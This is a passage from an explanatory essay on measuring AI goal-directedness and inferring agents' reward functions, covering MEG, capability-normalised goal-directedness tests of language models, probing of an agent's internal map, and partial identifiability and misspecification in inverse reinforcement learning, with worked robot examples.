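In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) ask how well the hypothesis that an agent is pursuing a given utility function *U* predicts its actions. (A utility function here plays the same role as a reward function.) They don't assume that the agent succeeds. For each possible level of success, they find the most random policy that achieves it. For a single choice, these policies are noisily rational, which means they take action *a* with probability proportional to e^(*βU*(*a*)). If *β* is 0, the agent chooses at random. The larger *β* is, the more reliably it takes the best action, and if *β* is negative, it tends to take the worst.

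Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, uses whichever *β* predicts the agent best:

MEG = max over *β* of the average of [ln π_*β*(*a*) − ln(1/*n*)].

Here *n* is the number of available actions, and the average is over what the agent actually does. MEG therefore measures how much better the prediction is than random guessing. If there are several decisions, MEG is the sum of their contributions.

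In their example, cheese is to a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. With a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the best *β* is ln 2, which predicts the 80% exactly. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

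A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure counts doing as badly as possible as evidence of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for any policy that does worse than random. Shallow Green would then get a positive score for winning, as long as it beats its opponent more often than a random player would. This change doesn't help much with the wasp, which probably found more sugar than an insect flying at random would, but also more traps.

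MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a simulated agent that crosses a grid to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. They first varied how often the agent acted at random. They calculated MEG for the task's reward function, and also used a small neural network to search for the utility function that gave the highest MEG.

| Rate of random actions | MEG for the task's reward function | MEG for the best utility function found |
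|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |

Both scores fall as the agent becomes less competent, so MEG doesn't distinguish having a goal from being good at reaching it. MacDermott and colleagues treat MEG as a measure of evidence for a goal, and clumsy behaviour is weaker evidence of one.

In another experiment, the agent always acted optimally while the goal grew from one square to four. MEG for the task's reward function fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies now did well and success was less remarkable. The highest MEG for any utility function stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked as if it were pursuing only those. An observer who picked the goal with the highest MEG would therefore choose a narrower goal than the real one.

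### Where the two measures disagree

A thermostat that makes 100 correct decisions to switch the heating on or off would get the maximum MEG, about 69, for keeping the room at the right temperature. Orseau and colleagues' formula would give a probability near one half that the thermostat is goal-directed, because a simple reactive rule predicts all 100 decisions equally well. MEG compares a goal only with random guessing, but Rogers's definition requires a comparison with other explanations, so a high MEG isn't enough to make behaviour goal-directed on that definition.

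The measures also make different assumptions about mistakes. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent is as likely to make a disastrous mistake as a harmless one, while MacDermott and colleagues assume that it makes worse mistakes less often. This probably explains why the cliff-walker with 10% random actions scored only 2.4 for the goal it was built to pursue. It acted at random just as often at the edge of the cliff, where mistakes are worse, and a MEG agent trying to avoid the cliff would have made fewer mistakes there. Orseau and colleagues' hypotheses would fit this agent well.

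Both measures require someone to choose first what the agent's goals could be about. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any agent that never acts randomly gets the maximum MEG if its utility can depend on its own actions, as in the greedy pair. They therefore see little point in measuring how far a language model is directed towards the text it produces. The observer has to name some outcome outside the agent's actions, and may pick the wrong one.

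Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their cases, a mouse searches for cheese in a maze that has none. Nothing it does affects whether it gets cheese, so its MEG is 0, the same as for a mouse that wanders aimlessly. In another, two mice compete for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard think a score describes only how well a formal model fits a system.

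A score does depend on the model. MacDermott and colleagues accept much of this, since they say that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't mean there isn't one. But an observer can still get a score wrong, because two observers who agree on the possible actions, outcomes and rival hypotheses must calculate the same number, and they can test whether it predicts what the agent does next.

### Language models that do less than they can

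Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including MEG, confuse goal-directedness with capability. They define it as an agent's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its capabilities − random performance).

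For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, the model's towers average 17 cm, and they would average 17.5 cm if it measured the blocks as well as it can. Its score is its actual gain over random pairs divided by its possible gain, or 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring ability allows.

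Everitt and colleagues estimated what a model could do by testing it on each part of a task separately, then simulating how well it would do the full task if it did each part as well as it had in those tests. One task was to build the tallest tower from blocks using noisy measurements, which the model could repeat as often as it liked. Another was to work out how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, the model also had to build those towers, while 20% of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant text sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined all of these. Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic attempted each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

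Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained well below what its capabilities allowed.

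The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence that the score measures a stable property. All eight date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence about current models. The method also assumes that a model performs as well as it can on the separate parts of a task. If it underperforms on those parts as much as on the full task, the estimate of its capabilities will be too low and its goal-directedness will look too high.

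Everitt and colleagues note that models may also score low because developers trained them to give short answers and finish quickly. A model that measures each block once may be making little effort to build a good tower, or may be pursuing a different goal very effectively. Their measure can't distinguish these cases because it is based only on the goal in the prompt.

### Errors that fit the agent's own map

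Rogers wanted to explain some of an agent's failures by its false beliefs, but an observer who can invent those beliefs can excuse any failure. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried instead to read the beliefs from inside the agent. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time.

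The model's share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on 7 × 7 grids to 78.7% on 15 × 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When the model needed a key to open a door, it collected the key and succeeded every time. But when there was a key and no door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. It may have had a weak second goal, or a habit from text about games in which keys are useful, and we can't tell which from the number of keys it collected.

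Arghal and colleagues then trained a small neural network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. It identified about 70% of the squares correctly, and usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. The researchers infer that inaccurate beliefs, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, caused a substantial share of the failures.

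Some of these matches could be luck. On most maps, one or two of the four possible moves are optimal, so roughly a quarter to a half of the model's mistakes would be optimal even on a map unrelated to its beliefs. In the most maze-like grids, only 37.4% of the mistakes were optimal on the reconstructed map. It also fit the model's behaviour as a whole less well than the real map did, since 82.5% of all moves were optimal on the reconstructed map and about 87% on the real one.

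When Arghal and colleagues allowed for several possible positions of the agent and the goal, the reconstructed maps fitted more of the moves than the real grid did. They take this as a sign that the model plans under uncertainty about where things are. But allowing more positions also makes more moves count as optimal, which is the kind of freedom that worried Rogers.

The researchers also tried to change the model's moves by altering its internal activity. Altering a single layer at the points where they had read the map had no effect. The moves changed only when they altered all the layers at once, and only at the part of the text that described the grid or just before the model gave its move. So the reconstructed map may contain information that the model has but doesn't use to produce its moves.

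## What can be inferred without a unique ranking

An observer sometimes has to act before deciding which explanation is best. If the rival explanations predict the same behaviour, the choice between them matters only to an observer who wants to help the agent. Taking the lamps away would help a robot that mistakes them for its charger but harm one that wants lamps.

Skalse and Abate (2024) make a similar distinction in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. A reward function that researchers infer only to imitate an expert needn't match what the expert wants, but it must if they want to know the expert's goals.

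When the planner is unknown, behaviour is compatible with any reward function. Knowing the planner helps a great deal, but the evidence usually narrows the reward function only to a set of several possibilities. The reward function is then called *partially identifiable*.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose a robot starts each trip in a hall. It can go straight to its charger, where the trip ends, or go to a lamp first and then to the charger. Its *discount factor* γ is 0.9, so a reward that comes one step later counts for 90% as much. Here are three invented reward functions:

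| Reward function | Hall to charger | Hall to lamp | Lamp to charger | Value of the route by the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6 |
| R₂ | 5 | 11 | −6 | 11 − 0.9 × 6 = 5.6 |
| R₃ | 5 | −7 | 14 | −7 + 0.9 × 14 = 5.6 |

Under R₂ the robot wants the lamp and dislikes leaving it, while under R₃ it dislikes the lamp and wants to move on. But under all three reward functions, the route by the lamp is worth 0.6 more than the direct route. A noisily rational robot therefore goes by the lamp 65% of the time whichever one it has, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching more trips.

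R₂ adds 9 to the first step of R₁ and takes 10 from the second. The 10 comes a step later and so counts as 9, and the two changes cancel. This kind of change is *potential shaping*. In general, we choose any number Φ(*s*) for each situation *s* and replace R with

R′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where action *a* leads from *s* to *s*′. For R₂, Φ is 10 at the lamp and 0 elsewhere. For R₃, it is −10 at the lamp.

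If an action has several possible outcomes, we can also move reward from one outcome to another as long as the action's average reward stays the same. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call this *S′-redistribution*. They prove that two reward functions give a noisily rational agent the same policy exactly when the functions differ by these two kinds of change. The same is true of a *maximum causal entropy* agent, which gives up some reward to keep its choices random.

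An agent that always acts optimally reveals less. Its policy stays the same as long as the same actions remain best in every situation. If the robot always goes by the lamp, the observer learns that this route is worth more than 5, but it could be worth 5.6 or 500.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the potential-shaping result to continuous states and actions, and adds that rewards can vary freely in cases the agent never encounters. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls the ambiguity "a fact about the model", so a better algorithm won't remove it.

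An observer can still get a unique answer by adopting a convention. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a normalisation to pick one representative from each set of equivalent reward functions. One possible representative sets each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability. For our robot, this gives −0.44 for going to the lamp, −1.04 for going straight to the charger, and 0 for going from the lamp to the charger. These rewards reproduce the behaviour exactly, but they only restate how often the robot takes each action, so, like the greedy pair, they are not evidence of what it wants.

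### When the ambiguity is harmless

A helper who takes over the steering in the same building can use any of the three reward functions, because they give each route the same value. Skalse and Abate (2024) show a more general result for noisily rational and maximum causal entropy agents in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the observer has the right planner and the environment stays the same, any reward function that fits the policy ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward function.

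An observer of an optimal agent can be sure only of the best policy. Suppose a third route, past a window, is worth 4. An optimal robot always takes the lamp route, so if someone blocks it, a helper won't know which of the other two is better. A noisily rational robot would take the lamp, direct and window routes 57%, 31% and 12% of the time, so a helper can infer from its mistakes the order of the routes and how large the differences are. Skalse and colleagues find something similar when people compare pairs of trips. If people make fewer mistakes when the difference in value is larger, their mistakes reveal more about their rewards than perfect comparisons would.

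The same ambiguity can be harmful when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate give an example of a robot on a slippery grid, to which we can add some numbers. When the robot tries to go right, it moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. The other directions work the same way.

| Where the robot moves | First reward function | Second reward function |
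|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 3 | −3 |
| Diagonally right | 0 | 3 |
| Straight left | −3 | 3 |
| Diagonally left | 0 | −3 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

Trying to go right earns 1 on average under both functions, trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0, so nobody can distinguish the two functions by watching the robot on this floor. But if someone dries the floor, so that the robot always moves in the direction it chooses, it should go right under the first function and left under the second.

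Skalse and Abate prove that for any change in the dynamics, even a tiny one at a single place, some reward functions that fit the old behaviour equally well will rank policies in opposite orders in the new environment. The grid example depends on letting rewards vary with where the robot ends up. If rewards depended only on the direction it tried to go, the two functions would be identical. Even then, potential shaping would cause problems if the discount factor changed.

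In games, other agents react to what an agent does, so a helper may care only about getting those reactions right. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) therefore studies how to infer a reward function that at least approximately preserves the agents' strategic behaviour, rather than the exact reward function. This is easier, but the paper shows that even this can be impossible if the observer sees only one fixed pair of policies.

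### When the observer assumes the wrong planner

These guarantees assume that the observer knows how the agent chooses. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which mistakes about how it chooses are safe.

| Planner the observer assumes | Errors that still give the right best policies | Errors that still give the right order of all policies |
|---|---|---|
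| Optimal | None | None |
| Noisily rational | Any, if the agent tries every action and takes the best ones most often | The wrong amount of randomness |
| Maximum causal entropy | The wrong amount of randomness, and some others that are hard to describe | The wrong amount of randomness |

If the robot goes by the lamp 90% of the time because it is less random than the observer thinks, the observer will infer that this route is worth 2.2 more than the direct one, when it is worth only 0.6 more. The observer overestimates the difference but still ranks the routes correctly. If the robot takes the direct route 70% of the time out of habit, although the lamp route is better, the observer will get the ranking wrong too.

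*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds how far an expert falls short of the best policy when the observer misjudges the expert's randomness. The bound grows with the square of the proportional error, so it is 25 times as large for an error of 50% as for one of 10%.

Other errors are more dangerous. Skalse and Abate's later work shows that a slightly wrong discount factor may not lead to a reward function with similar consequences, although in the 2022 paper they thought it probably would. In the later work, they measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order, 1 means that the orders are opposite, and unrelated functions are about 0.5 apart. If the discount factor or the dynamics are even slightly wrong, the observer can't guarantee that the distance between the inferred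 and true reward functions is below 0.5.

For example, suppose the robot's discount factor is 0.9 but the observer thinks it is 0.899. To the observer, a reward function that gives 904.6 for reaching the lamp, −1,000 for going on to the charger and 5 for the direct route fits the behaviour, because the route by the lamp is worth 904.6 − 899 = 5.6. With the correct discount factor, that route is worth only 4.6, so the direct route is better.

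This is a worst case, and the numbers are implausibly large for a choice in which only 0.6 is at stake. An observer who could assume that all rewards lie between −20 and 20 would get the right order here. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, but point out that the restricted set must still include the true one.

They also show that small errors about the policy can be serious. A robot that slightly prefers left might turn left 50.5% of the time, and one with the opposite preference 49.5%, so an observer can easily confuse them. Excluding reward functions with small values doesn't help, because potential shaping can make the values large without changing how much the agent can gain or lose by its choices. But the measure of distance compares losses with the most the agent could gain or lose. An almost indifferent robot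 has very little to gain or lose, so the loss from the mistake is tiny in absolute terms.

Skalse and Abate call measures of this kind canonical "in a certain sense". A small distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, and any two measures with this property differ by at most constant factors. The result helps in judging how bad an error would be. However, the measures compare reward functions with each other, not with the evidence, and because of the constant factors, two such measures can rank two candidates differently by closeness to the truth.

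Learning the planner from data could reduce these errors. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour that may be arbitrarily bad, though the training needs examples with known rewards. An agent's planner may also change during observation. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for modelling human error assumed a fixed policy. For example, a robot that hasn't discovered the lamp yet will take the direct route, whatever it would later prefer.

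### Which explanations to keep

An observer who has several explanations can start by discarding the dominated ones. In the original example with 40 junctions, this removes only D and loses almost nothing. Discarding is riskier when the question is about a goal, because it would have removed the engineer's sensible claim that the robot wants its charger and kept the shorter claim that it wants nothing. Discarding a dominated explanation is therefore safe only if the criteria cover everything the observer cares about.

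The observer could then keep every explanation that remains. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how recent research has shifted towards learning the entire set of reward functions that fit the behaviour. This set can be too large to be useful, especially if the agent's goal may change over time, because the ambiguity can then arise at every step. The paper narrows the set by assuming, for example, that the reward function changes as few times as possible.

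A constant reward fits any behaviour because it makes every action equally good. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) therefore adds a penalty for reward functions that make actions nobody demonstrated look optimal. Many reward functions may still remain, so it then picks the one under which the demonstrators outperform a baseline policy by the most, where the baseline is known, or assumed, to be much worse. For the robot, the baseline might be driving at random. This gives a usable answer, but the claim that random driving is worse for the robot is a normative assumption.

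If the observer only needs predictions, averaging those of the different explanations may be enough, though this requires a prior. By code length, B was about 72 times as probable as C. When the lamp is on the right, B with a 10% error rate predicts a right turn with 90% probability, and C with 25%. The weighted average is 89%, so it hardly matters whether the observer averages the two or just uses B.

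The observer can also report the range of weights for which each explanation comes first, which may be all a reader needs. A reader whose weight falls outside B's range can choose A or C instead. The ranges are of little help to a reader who has no idea how much weight to give an error. The observer should also choose the criteria before seeing which explanation ranks first under them.

### Acting on several explanations at once

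A cautious observer might act only on conclusions that all the remaining explanations share. If the lamp is on the left at the next junction, B and C both predict a left turn, while A predicts nothing. If the lamp is on the right, B and C disagree.

The reward functions in the set may share no conclusion that a helper can act on. If the set contains both R and its negative, −R, any action that is better than another under R is worse under −R. A helper who acts only on shared conclusions would then have no reason to do anything, and doing nothing can also be harmful.

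Another rule is to limit the helper's worst-case regret. Suppose someone locks the door between the lamp and the charger, so that a trip to the lamp now ends there. Going to the lamp is worth 2 under R₁, 11 under R₂ and −7 under R₃, and going to the charger is still worth 5. The helper's average regret would be:

| What the helper does | Regret if R₁ is true | Regret if R₂ is true | Regret if R₃ is true | Worst case |
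|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers to the lamp | 3 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Steers to the charger | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Steers to the lamp one time in three, at random | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Lets the robot choose | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

Choosing at random has the lowest worst-case regret of the ways to steer. Someone who thought the three reward functions equally probable would steer to the charger instead, because its average regret is 2, compared with 3 for choosing at random.

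The random choice also depends on which reward functions are in the set. If we allow potential shaping with Φ equal to 100 or −100 at the lamp, the worst-case regret is 93 for steering to the lamp and 87 for steering to the charger. If we allow any value of Φ, both are unlimited, so the helper has to assume some limit on the rewards. If the robot's randomness is unknown, the helper also has to decide how to compare the scales of different reward functions, because multiplying R₂ by ten would multiply its regrets by ten. These decisions affect the result much as weights do.

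Worst-case reasoning can still do better than imitation. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* cites Syed and Schapire (2007), who treated the problem as a game and showed that the resulting policy may outperform the human it learned from.

Letting the robot choose does much better than any way of steering it, because the robot acts on its own reward function and the helper doesn't need to know which one it is. But this assumes that the robot knows about the locked door and is still noisily rational. If it kept going to the lamp 65% of the time out of habit, the worst-case regret of letting it choose would be about 7.7, which is higher than that of steering it to the charger.

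### Looking for the observation that separates them

The robot's choice is also informative. With the door locked, it should go to the lamp about 5% of the time under R₁, 99.8% under R₂ and almost never under R₃. One trip is usually enough to tell whether R₂ is true. Telling R₁ and R₃ apart takes longer, because the robot would usually go straight to the charger under both. If R₁ were true, the observer would need to watch about 62 trips to have a 95% chance of seeing the robot go to the lamp at least once.

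This agrees with Skalse and colleagues' result that two sources of evidence together leave less ambiguity than either does alone, provided that each rules out some reward functions that the other allows. They found that most kinds of evidence from a single environment are ambiguous in similar ways, so they suggest combining evidence from several environments. For the robot, this means watching some trips with the door open and some with it locked.

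The observer can choose an experiment using the *weight of evidence*, the logarithm of how many times more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another. Before an experiment, the observer can work out the weight of each possible result, then choose the experiment with the highest expected weight. Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)*, use the measure after the fact, to pick out the observation that best explains why a program attributed a goal to an agent. Their explanations matched people's in over 73% of scenarios from a puzzle game.

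Experiments take time, and some could harm the agent. If R₃ is true, each trip to the lamp with the door locked leaves the robot 12 worse off than going to the charger. The observer also has to assume that the experiment doesn't change what the robot wants.
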